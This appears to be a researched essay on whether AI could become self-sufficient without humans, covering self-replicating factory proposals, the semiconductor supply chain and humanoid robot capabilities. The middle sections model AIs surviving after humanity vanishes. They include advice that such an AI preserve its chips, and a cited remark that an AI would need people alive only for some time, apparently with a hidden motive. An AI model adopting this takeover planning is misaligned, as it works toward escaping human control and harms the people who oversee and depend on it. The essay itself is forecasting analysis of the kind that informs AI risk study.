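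Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, found the same problem in their plan for industry on the Moon. Its supplies would come from Earth, and the cost of launching parts would rise with every doubling of the industry. They concluded that within a few decades even tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch, so the Moon would need its own lithography machines.

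### Why weight misleads

Preliminary studies from around 1980 estimated achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent by weight. They covered specific kinds of space manufacturing in which the plant did not copy itself, so they don't show that a self-replicating factory would do as well. The NASA team called the remaining 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people must eat because their bodies cannot make them. Its examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

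Heavy parts are often the easiest to make. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, compared industrial machines by how long each takes to produce its own weight in goods. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26. By contrast, Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains. A factory that started making chips would add tonnes of equipment to save a few grams of imports, and would then have to make that equipment's parts too. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) similarly notes that a lunar factory with full closure would need more manufacturing processes than one with 80 per cent closure, and so would weigh more.

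It therefore makes sense for a space programme to import chips. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who founded the Space Studies Institute to develop space manufacturing, recommended this in 1990. He wanted self-replication only for the heavy, repetitive components. But a factory that must survive the loss of its suppliers has to make its own chips, however little they weigh. Without them, a factory with 99.9 per cent closure by weight could still build diggers and furnaces, but it would have no way to control them.

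A factory can make nearly every part of its product and still be unable to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle report that Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit came close to full closure in making cars, taking in iron ore, coal and rubber and turning out finished vehicles. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to make its steelworks, its glass plant and the machines inside them.

### Smaller seeds and more help from people

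Other designers have tried to reduce the starting mass or the doubling time, usually by leaving more of the work to people. O'Neill's institute held workshops between 1978 and 1980 that considered lunar factories of 15 to 107 tonnes. According to Freitas and Merkle, the participants expected these factories to double in 90 days and cost well under $10 billion. The factories would copy only part of themselves. The participants thought full autonomy was uneconomical and unnecessary, because people on Earth could do many of the jobs by radio and video. They also thought someone would have to be in space to make repairs, because no machine of the time could deal with every possible breakdown.

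In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of small robots, which they called auxons, that would run on ceramic tracks among solar panels in deserts on Earth. Diggers would scrape up topsoil, carriers would take it to electric ovens, and other robots would make the extracted materials into more panels, tracks and auxons. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* described their vision of such machines covering the White Sands area of New Mexico within a few decades. The auxon population would double every three to six months, largely without human help.

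Lackner and Wendt kept to the ten most common elements in desert soil, which avoids the copper problem. The colony would process little more material than it used, and its chemical processes would need no other elements. But Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt did not list the elements in the auxons themselves, or in the furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant, so they had not demonstrated full closure of materials. The ovens would also run at up to 2,300°C, at which hydrogen could leak out and explode in air.

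Metzger and colleagues proposed starting instead with machines that cannot copy themselves and improving them over several generations. The first machines come from Earth and are sophisticated, but they can make only crude successors out of poor metal. Metzger's team compares these successors to the machinery of the 1700s. Each generation then makes better materials and machines, with engineers on Earth supplying the knowledge.

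Imports shrink in stages. Earth first sends whole machines, then boxes of electronics, and then only the chips, which lunar workshops mount on circuit boards they have made themselves. The fourth generation builds lithography machines and the fifth makes chips. People operate the robots remotely at first, but by the sixth generation the robots work almost alone. In the model, this takes as little as 12 tonnes of landed equipment over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 humanoid robots. Landing 41 tonnes to support faster manufacturing could produce as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and 100,000 humanoid robots.

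These are impressive savings over a 100-tonne seed, but Metzger and colleagues assumed the difficult step. They expected that, after another couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". If robots could do that, much of the closure problem would be solved on Earth as well. Metzger and colleagues also left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth, and described their assessment as very rough.

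Shubov's "guided" factory would have no autonomy. People on Earth would probably operate a factory on the Moon remotely, while astronauts would run one on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt. The factory would make simple machines and parts and import the most complicated machinery. Shubov expected the team of astronauts to grow with the factory, so its need for labour would double when its mass doubled, much like its need for imports. He thought that designing just the section of the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

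He also doubted that a lunar base could make solar cells, because laying down semiconductor films less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick may be too complicated there. He suggested shipping the cells from Earth and covering them with lunar glass. If he is right, the NASA seed could not extend its solar roof by itself and would depend on Earth for solar cells as well as chips.

| Design | Starting equipment | Growth | Brought in from outside | Work for people |
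|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Studies Institute, 1978–80 | 15–107 tonnes | Doubles in 90 days | Parts the factory does not copy | Remote control from Earth, repairs in space |
| NASA team, 1980 | 100 tonnes | Doubles in one working year | Nothing, or 5–10 per cent to save effort | None intended, supervision possible |
| Lackner and Wendt, 1995 | A solar array and a colony of small robots | Doubles in 3–6 months | Nothing intended, full closure not shown | Little |
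| Metzger and colleagues | 12–41 tonnes, landed in stages | About 20 years to build up with 12 tonnes | Chips until the fifth generation | Remote control, then supervision |
| Shubov | Minimum mass still to be worked out | Under a year would be fast enough for a large colony in two decades | The most complicated machinery | Operators or astronauts throughout |

None of the doubling times comes from a working machine. They range from 90 days for the workshops to two calendar years for the NASA design, a factor of eight, although the starting masses overlap. Much of that difference is due to what each group chose to assume. The shorter times are also for a system that copies only part of itself and for one whose designers had not shown where all its materials would come from.

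### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

A factory could also avoid the chip problem by using electronics that are easier to make. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks making modern solid-state electronics from lunar materials is impractical, so he proposes vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. A tube controls a current by steering electrons through a vacuum. In an interview for *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he said that the tubes would need essentially nickel, tungsten, glass and Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, and that a lunar factory could produce all of these.

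In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery hypothesizes more broadly that if a 3D printer can make both electric motors and vacuum tubes from the few materials available on the Moon, it can make the essential parts of any robot, including another printer. It would then be a universal constructor, much like von Neumann's constructor A. Ellery lists about ten basic materials that would cover everything a robotic spacecraft has to do, from structure to sensors. Salt, one of the chemicals used to process them, would still come from Earth.

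Tubes are much bigger than transistors, so a conventional processor made of them would quickly become enormous. Ellery proposes building neural networks directly as electrical circuits, with no general-purpose processor. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) describes one possible design, in which a magnetic memory holds the instructions and a 3D printer reads them and prints the circuit for the job.

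The experiments have not got nearly that far. When Ellery gave the interview, his group had made a small motor with some 3D-printed parts. He expected a fully printed one within months but thought the electronics would take much longer. *Are self replicating machines feasible* describes "preliminary attempts" at printable motors and electronics and concludes that self-replicating machines are within reach, which goes well beyond what a partly printed motor shows.

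Even if the printing works, tubes raise the reliability problem that worried von Neumann. Fault-tolerant circuits might cope with this. But today, the AI models that could plan and run a whole industry need chips with billions of transistors, and no practical number of tubes could replace them. A factory with tube electronics could perhaps control its own diggers and furnaces, but for harder tasks it would need instructions from computers it could not build.

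### How far anyone has got

The NASA report set out four stages for developing a self-replicating factory on Earth. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy must then do the same, which the team called the fertility test. In phase B, the robot also assembles useful products. In phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, so it has to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

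The Cornell cubes belong in phase A, and RepRap did a little of phase C by printing its own plastic pieces. Only phase D would produce a factory able to start from the ground, and it remains a design on paper.

The NASA team had expected faster progress. It pointed to a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open, where robots would make other robots with about 100 supervisors. The team thought that, with enough money and staff, the automation for making and assembling the lunar factory's parts could be ready within 10 to 20 years, or by 2000 at the latest. In 1990 O'Neill also named 2000 as a realistic date for the first pilot plants in space. His institute approved a "Quest for Self-Replicating Systems" in 1996, but by 2003 it had not found a research proposal that met its criteria for funding.

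Nobody has built a complete self-replicating factory. Shubov said so in 2021, and no working system appears to have been reported since. He thought the first might not be built until after people had colonised the Solar System.

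## The people and suppliers that computers depend on today

Only the world economy can make every part of a computer today, and people work at every stage. A lunar factory could import its chips, but AI systems without people would have to make new ones as the old ones wore out. One processor's route from the quartz mine to the data centre shows roughly how much human work machines would have to take over.

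### Quartz, silicon and wafers

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon sliced from a single large crystal. To grow the crystal, manufacturers melt purified silicon in a bowl called a crucible and slowly pull a seed crystal up from the melt. The crucible must be made of extremely pure quartz so that it does not contaminate the silicon. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* calls these crucibles a sometimes overlooked key to the process. The silicon itself can come from more ordinary quartz, so machines that made their own chips would need both kinds of quartz.

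Goodin's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026), written for the US Geological Survey, reports that two companies produce high-purity quartz around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. They crush, wash and sort a rock that also contains feldspar and mica, then purify the quartz with chemicals and heat. At least one of them sends its product overseas for further processing. According to *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, by the commodities consultancy CRU, these two firms, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, are the only ones in the world that can make the best grades economically and at scale. *Semiconductor’s Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), a newsletter from the investment firm Konvoy, puts Spruce Pine's share of the world's high-purity quartz at 70 to 90 per cent. Goodin had no figure for world production, so that range is rough.

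Sibelco says its two ore bodies have a combined life of more than 100 years. A stoppage would also take time to affect the chip factories. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene shut down both companies, and floods tore out more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line. Yet Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reports that the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Infineon expected no significant disruption, because they had enough stock.

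Alternatives to Spruce Pine quartz are less pure or more expensive. In April 2025 China announced quartz deposits of more than 35 million tons, but early tests reached a purity of only 99.995 to 99.998 per cent, against more than 99.999 per cent at Spruce Pine, which means at least two to five times as much impurity. Manufacturers could also use factory-grown quartz crystals, but Goodin says they seldom do because of the price. The price might not matter for machines with no customers, but they would have one more industry to run.

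China refines 80 to 90 per cent of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025).

The finished wafers go to firms such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, including many of the most advanced AI chips. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists five suppliers of raw wafers, identified only by letters, and five each of chemicals, gases, lithographic materials and polishing materials. Three suppliers account for 55 per cent of its net procurement. TSMC's staff audit the wafer makers' quality systems. They also visit suppliers' plants to give managers and frontline workers hands-on training in statistical process control, a way of spotting when a production line is drifting before it produces bad material.

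### The machines that print the circuits

A chip factory, or fab, builds each chip in layers. For each patterned layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch material away or add more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and that they cost $180 million to $380 million each.

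ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. The company sold 535 machines that year. In its results, ASML (2026) counted 300 new and 27 used lithography systems, so the rest were presumably equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers. These are very few machines by the standards of most industries, and they have to equip advanced fabs everywhere. One of the newer EUV models can process 230 wafers an hour.

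A quarter of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. This is probably the clearest sign in the accounts of how much work lithography machines need after delivery. ASML also reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory. Salvaging parts is therefore already normal in the industry, but it takes skilled people and a working factory to refurbish them.

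ASML has its own bottlenecks. An analysis of its accounts on longform.social describes the German optics company Carl Zeiss as a sole supplier. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, partly to pay for more capacity. *The Machine Behind AI*, an unsigned online survey of the supply chain, places the suppliers of EUV optics and lasers within 200 kilometres of one another. ASML's lithography machines also contain rare-earth magnets, so they depend on the same Chinese refineries as much of the rest of the electronics industry. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on rare earths in early 2024. China has since suspended those restrictions until November 2026.

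### What people do in a fab

TSMC and its subsidiaries had the capacity to process the equivalent of more than 17 million 12-inch wafers in 2025. Much of this work is automated. A transport system carries the wafers between machines, software schedules which wafers each machine processes next, and image-recognition systems check for defects.

TSMC nevertheless had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025:

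| Job | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerks | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

The number of technicians hardly rose, as one would expect if machines are taking over routine factory work. But the number of professionals rose by more than 4,000, so automation has not yet made TSMC less dependent on people overall. Lee, in his debate with Cotra, guessed that fabs have automated most of their routine tasks and keep people because machines break down at all hours and repairing them takes very specific knowledge. TSMC's figures fit that guess, although job titles don't show how many hours people spend on repairs. Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026 that the company's chairman, C. C. Wei, worries that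 Taiwan's low birth rate will make it hard to find enough engineers and technicians in future.

### Packaging, servers and electricity

A finished wafer holds many chips, which have to be cut apart and packaged. For AI processors, packaging means mounting the chips that calculate next to stacks of fast memory, on a base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC has been extending its automated transport from the fabs to packaging and had to develop a new wafer carrier to do it. *The Machine Behind AI* identifies memory and packaging as the tightest limits on AI hardware in 2025 and 2026. It also reports that one corridor of western Taiwan contains TSMC's fabs, other packaging firms, makers of the boards under the chips and the headquarters of server manufacturers. TSMC is developing a system to restart its wafer transport faster after earthquakes.

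Workers then fit the processors into servers, install the servers in racks and cable them together. A large data centre may need millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, according to the IMF, and people have to maintain the pumps, pipes and filters. It also needs a fibre-optic connection, which depends on the workers Lee mentions on telephone poles and in crawl spaces.

Every stage of production needs electricity, and TSMC alone uses nearly 10 per cent of Taiwan's supply. Electricity reaches chips through large transformers, which change its voltage, and *The Machine Behind AI* reports waiting times of 128 to 144 weeks for new ones. *Counting Atoms*, another unsigned online analysis, lists measures that a wartime effort could take against such shortages, including training more coil winders, who wind the wire for transformers, and building more plants to polish mirrors. Even with such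 an effort, it expects most bottlenecks to take at least three to five years to clear. Neither site is a strong source, but both suggest that parts of the supply chain still depend on slow, skilled manual work.

### The missing headcount

Cotra suggests that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, but she says this figure is a guess. TSMC and ASML together employ about 135,000 people, less than 1 per cent of even 20 million. If she is right, nearly all the people she counts work further back in the supply chain, in mines, chemical plants, power companies, transport and the firms that supply them.

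The number also depends on how one counts. The IMF thinks data centres could come to use 2 per cent of the world's copper. If a mine with 1,000 workers sold 2 per cent of its copper to builders of data centres, 20 of its workers would support AI by share of output. But 20 people could not run the mine, so if the other 980 vanished, AI's copper would stop as well. Under the plague test, therefore, all 1,000 workers count, at least until someone builds a smaller mine. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, made the related point that chips and energy are very hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

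Cotra has called for a map of the supply chain, which would help settle such questions. Besides the headcount, it would show how far TSMC and the power companies have automated their physical work, and which tasks people do and which robots do. No such map appears to exist.

The nearest thing to Cotra's map is Globaia's *AI chain*, an interactive map of about 400 mines, plants, fabs and offices. It shows whether materials, equipment, designs, power, data or services pass between the stages, and highlights the 20 riskiest. A companion map, *AI supply chain*, marks the stages where one company or region controls most of the supply. Both maps show places and dependencies, not jobs. Cotra's map could build on them, but someone would still have to find out who does what at each site.

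*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to keep itself going, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. Yamakawa asked several language models to rate how hard each would be to achieve with different amounts of human help. He concluded that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, and much less time with human assistance. The century estimate deserves little weight because it comes from the "common sense" of 2024 language models, and the list itself grew out of a conversation with ChatGPT.

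### If everyone vanished now

Without people, electricity would fail first. A grid has to match supply to demand from second to second, and most of its power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. Automatic controls would keep the grid running for a while, until some stations ran out of fuel or an unrepaired fault overloaded neighbouring lines. Data centres have backup generators, but these typically carry only days' worth of fuel.

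It is unclear how long the grid would last. Guesses in online discussions of the scenario range from two weeks to a few months, but they are not based on a model of a real grid. The time would also vary by place. For example, a hydroelectric dam needs no fuel deliveries and might supply a small area long after the wider network had failed.

The blackout would stop the chips but leave most of them intact, since a processor switches off without power and ages slowly in a dry building. The blackout would do more harm to the fabs. Half-finished wafers would probably be scrap, and no one could use the clean rooms until they had filtered air again. Warehouses would still hold the stocks of crucibles, gases and wafers that keep chip production going after a hurricane, but these would be useless until the power returned.

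AI systems in ordinary data centres would stop when the grid failed, and nobody would be left to restart it. Only AIs and robots that already had their own source of power could begin a recovery.

### A race against wear

If some AIs do keep their power, they inherit an enormous stock of machines, but that stock shrinks every year, and they must restore production before too few machines are left. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years.

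Take a million working processors and assume that one in six fails each year, which gives an average life of six years. Assume also that the AIs need at least 200,000 to plan and direct the rebuilding. If *N* is the starting number, *M* the minimum and *f* the fraction that fails each year, the time until the stock falls to the minimum is

T = ln(N/M) / ln(1/(1 − f))

Here that comes to 8.8 years. By then, the machines must be making about 33,000 processors a year, enough to replace one sixth of 200,000. If their first fab opens in year 12, it will be too late, because only about 112,000 processors will be left.

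Starting with two million processors would extend the 8.8-year deadline by just 3.8 years, while halving the failure rate would extend it to 18.5 years. An AI in this position should therefore put preserving its chips ahead of collecting more. It could keep them cool, run them gently and leave most switched off until needed.

Robots are likely to wear out sooner than chips. Suppose the AIs start with 100,000 robots, and half of those still working break beyond repair each year. If the AIs can build one working robot from the parts of every two broken ones, the net loss falls to a quarter each year.

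| Year | Processors (one in six fails) | Robots without salvage | Robots with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 694,000 | 25,000 | 56,000 |
| 5 | 402,000 | 3,100 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 162,000 | 98 | 5,600 |

If the work needs at least 10,000 robots, the deadline is 3.3 years without salvage and 8 years with it. Whichever essential stock runs down first sets the deadline for everything. Salvage works only while different robots fail in different ways. If the same elbow motor wears out in all of them, swapping parts won't produce a working robot.

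All of these rates are assumptions, and constant failure rates are a simplification. If most processors lasted six years and then failed together, the stock would collapse in about year seven. A large transformer can run for decades, so the greater danger is that a storm or a fault destroys it when nobody can make another.

For comparison, dnhkng gives three to five years for building an advanced fab with human builders and a working economy to supply them. Machines that inherited existing fabs could skip much of the construction, but they would have to restore the power first, then the chemical plants and other suppliers, and only then the fabs. If each of these three stages took three years, the total would be nine years, slightly too long for the million processors in the example. A modest change in any of the assumptions would reverse this result.

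### Salvage and solar panels

Some people think this makes the problem look harder than it is. One thought experiment from an online debate begins with a single AI as clever as John von Neumann, running on one chip beside a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots. Then everyone else on Earth dies. The robots can run another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and solar panel, and they can build more robots from scavenged parts. The scenario is meant to challenge the claim that something essential would break within weeks.

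The opponent in that debate had argued that the power would fail long before AIs could build new processors. He had overlooked solar panels, and once he understood that the AI did not rely on the grid, he conceded that it could rebuild the supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully. The remaining technical problem was that many home solar systems are wired to shut down when the grid does. The first debater replied that a resourceful engineer could solve this with car batteries and common electronics.

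That is a good answer to the claim that everything would be over in weeks, but today's AI would need more than one solar panel. If a server draws 10 kilowatts day and night, and each 400-watt panel averages a fifth of its rated output, the server needs 125 panels, plus batteries for the night. Robots could find these in any solar farm, so supplying power at this scale would take more labour than invention.

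Salvage helps less with the later stages. A machine population that grows by collecting chips depends on parts that are no longer being made. It can multiply quickly for a few years, but it has to start making its own chips before the old ones fail. The outcome depends on meeting that deadline, which the concession that such an AI could rebuild "slowly" leaves out. The thought experiment also assumes robots that can do any manual work a skilled person can, which today's robots cannot.

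AI Impacts doubts that an AI could be confident of succeeding. Even with perfect robot hands, it would need the skills to work in a fab, which most people would find hard to learn even though their hands are capable of the work. The AI could be sure only if it had tested itself on the entire supply chain, which people would notice much more easily than a hidden motive. One reader objected that the argument never looked at the problem from the AI's side and so missed obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people alive for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Nobody in either exchange worked out an answer.

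### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee suggests that a lack of know-how could cause a long delay even if the machines have enough manual labour. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, while the equipment, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remained, restarting the fabs could quite possibly take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid one particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, which workers have but have not written down. AI Impacts notes that engineers pass on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

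The estimate of decades is an intuition, and some tacit knowledge is now being written down. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. An AI with access to those records would know far more than the textbooks contain. The company is also turning its engineers' experience into standard software procedures. But engineers can register only what they can put into words, and the number of secrets also suggests how much a newcomer would have to learn.

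One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee wasn't sure that it is, since a company would save the salaries of thousands of workers but its fabs might not run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle to building them outside Taiwan might be transferring tacit knowledge. If so, that strengthens Cotra's case, because an AI that had learned the work could be copied to every new site. But the AI has to be trained while there are still workers to learn from, so this wouldn't help if everyone vanished today.

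Her other reply would apply even then. A sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Whether this would be quick enough depends on how long each trial takes. If a wafer spends three months in the fab, 8.8 years leaves time for only about 35 consecutive runs. The AI could learn faster by testing many settings in parallel or practising single steps, but every trial would use up wafers, chemicals and spare parts that nobody was replacing.

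Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and her forecast relies on both kinds of progress. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They agree that companies will try to automate the valuable work in fabs. Collier asked about the many obscure suppliers further back in the supply chain, where training an AI for each specialised job may not be worth the cost. Cotra expects general-purpose robots trained on a wide range of physical work to do most of those jobs.

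## Robots as a replacement for human hands

General-purpose robots would need a wide range of manual skills to take over the jobs that aren't worth automating individually. They would have to assemble products (including more robots), put up new buildings and power lines, and service the power stations, pumps and chip-making machines that AI depends on. They would also have to work in the mines and crawl spaces and on the telephone poles that Lee mentions, where no two sites are alike and workers often have to find a fitting by feel.

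Assembly-line work is much easier for a robot than repair. The line brings the same part to the same place every few seconds, so a robot bolted to the floor can repeat one motion all day. Repair is less predictable because machines break in different ways, and the fault is often behind something else. Yet repair is the job the robots most need to do, because without it their own numbers would soon fall.

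Humanoid robots attract so much investment because, in principle, they could use the same doors, ladders and tools as people. Their numbers are growing quickly, but few yet do a factory worker's job.

### How many there are and what they do

The consultancy Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), while the market research firm IDC (2026) estimated more than 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a figure in between. Most of the robots came from China. The American companies Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to Omdia data reported by Fortune (2026).

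The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Two Chinese industry bodies claim much higher numbers for China alone, one over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) and the other over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

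Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Unitree, which mostly makes robots with legs, complains that its rival AgiBot counts machines with a human-like torso on wheels as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). For self-sufficiency, whether a robot has legs or wheels matters only where it has to climb.

IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figures of more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January. The table combines Omdia's figures for 2025 with Counterpoint's for 2026. Each company's third-quarter figure is its market share multiplied by 16,000.

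| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | not given | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| All makers | about 13,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

Most of these robots perform, teach or collect data. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, entertainment accounted for 33.6 per cent of shipments. Research and data production, in which robots record movements that other robots can learn from, accounted for 27 per cent, and robots that guide or serve visitors made up 19 per cent. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8 per cent and logistics for 4.9 per cent, together about 3,900 robots.

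Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70 per cent of shipments went to "industrial and commercial applications". The two firms may still be describing much the same market, because a company that rents out dancing robots is also a commercial customer.

Some factories use humanoids for production work. AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots load and unload machines and do some assembly for the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson. Galbot says it has successfully tested its robots on the production lines of the battery maker CATL. Its robots have also moved from trials to the daily running of pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan. The pharmacies' stock changes constantly and they are open around the clock, which exposes faults that laboratory tests miss.

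Sources disagree on how far this has gone. The Chinese industry report with the 40,000 figure claims that the sector has moved beyond small trials into routine use at scale. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which covers the same announcement, describes robots at work on "trial factory lines". Counterpoint's associate director, Ethan Qi, said in December 2026 that manufacturing and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage. He expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Counterpoint does not sell robots, and Qi's account is consistent with the firm's own breakdown of shipments.

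### How well they work

UBTech has published one of the few figures for a humanoid's performance in a factory. It told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 reaches 30 to 50 per cent of a human worker's productivity (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). The robot moves parts between stations, stacks boxes and looks for defects. UBTech is aiming for 80 per cent by 2027. The current figure is the company's own claim, but UBTech has little reason to understate it.

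Low speed alone would not rule such a robot out, because at 40 per cent of a person's pace it could do as much in a 20-hour day as a person does in an eight-hour shift. A bigger limitation is that different tasks need different hands, and a person has to swap them because the S2 can't. UBTech is developing a single hand that would do several jobs. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, told the newspaper that many humanoid deployments in China were still demonstrations, and Airbus described its project with UBTech as "very early testing".

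UBTech unveiled a successor, the Walker S3, in November 2026. *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (TechNode, 2026) reports that it has a longer operating time and more onboard computing power. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the eight-hour battery life depends on two batteries that can be changed in 30 seconds while the robot stays on. These are the company's specifications, and they don't measure how much work the robot gets done.

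Researchers have measured success rates more carefully, although on much smaller tasks. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and Chen (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, let a general-purpose AI model command robot arms directly and adjust its actions as the task unfolded. The model succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across twelve tasks and three robots, without training on those tasks. On the RoboLab-120 benchmark it succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent for the best specialist system trained to turn images and instructions into movements.

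This is a large improvement, but a factory needs a success rate far higher than 104 out of 108. If every step of a job succeeded at that rate and a single failure ruined the job, a ten-step job would succeed 69 per cent of the time and a fifty-step job only 15 per cent. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better. On a separate set of two-armed tasks, the system's failure rate fell by a factor of 4.6 when it had a memory that carried over from one attempt to the next.

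Results like these are hard to compare. *X2Real* (2026) points out that laboratories use different robots, surroundings and test procedures, and that few have enough robots for large trials. Small changes can also matter a lot, and according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general-purpose systems are usually more sensitive to a moved camera or a different starting position than to new lighting or backgrounds. A factory manager would want to know about repeatability, speed and safety, but the same paper notes that such benchmarks concentrate instead on how well robots cope with unfamiliar conditions.

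The most important missing number is how many hours a humanoid works before it breaks down. No maker appears to have published it.

### Factories that run without people

Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the floor. The best-known example belongs to FANUC, the Japanese company whose robot-making plant impressed the NASA team in 1980. Press accounts since the early 2000s have described its robots building other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. These runs don't show that the factory could repair or replace its own machines, because parts still have to arrive from outside and technicians have to fix whatever has broken by the end of the month.

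UBTech opened a plant in the Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 to build humanoid robots. The plant covers about 14,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, both walking and wheeled, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* gives a rate of one robot every ten minutes and mentions a fully automated warehouse.

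A factory that makes one robot every ten minutes needs 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, to make 10,000. Running around the clock at that pace, it would make more than 52,000 a year. UBTech's target therefore looks like the output of a factory working a single shift, though the company may be allowing for slow days. Neither account lists the steps that people perform.

Counterpoint reports that Tesla and Figure AI also plan production lines where robots would do some of the work. Even if robots did all the assembly, these plants would only reach phase A of NASA's four stages, because the motors, gears, batteries and chips would still come from other factories.

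Accounts of automated work elsewhere mention some of the jobs left to people. In her debate with Lee, Cotra describes almost fully automated factories in which someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee adds that people carry a box of parts to the robot, unload the self-driving truck and repair the robot when it stops. Changing the Walker S2's hands is another such job. Only the repairs sound difficult, but the line cannot run for long unless someone does all of these jobs.

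### Whether hands or control hold robots back

Robots may be poor at manual work because of inadequate hands or inadequate control software. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks companies are neglecting the sense of touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips numbed by an anaesthetic, she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long.

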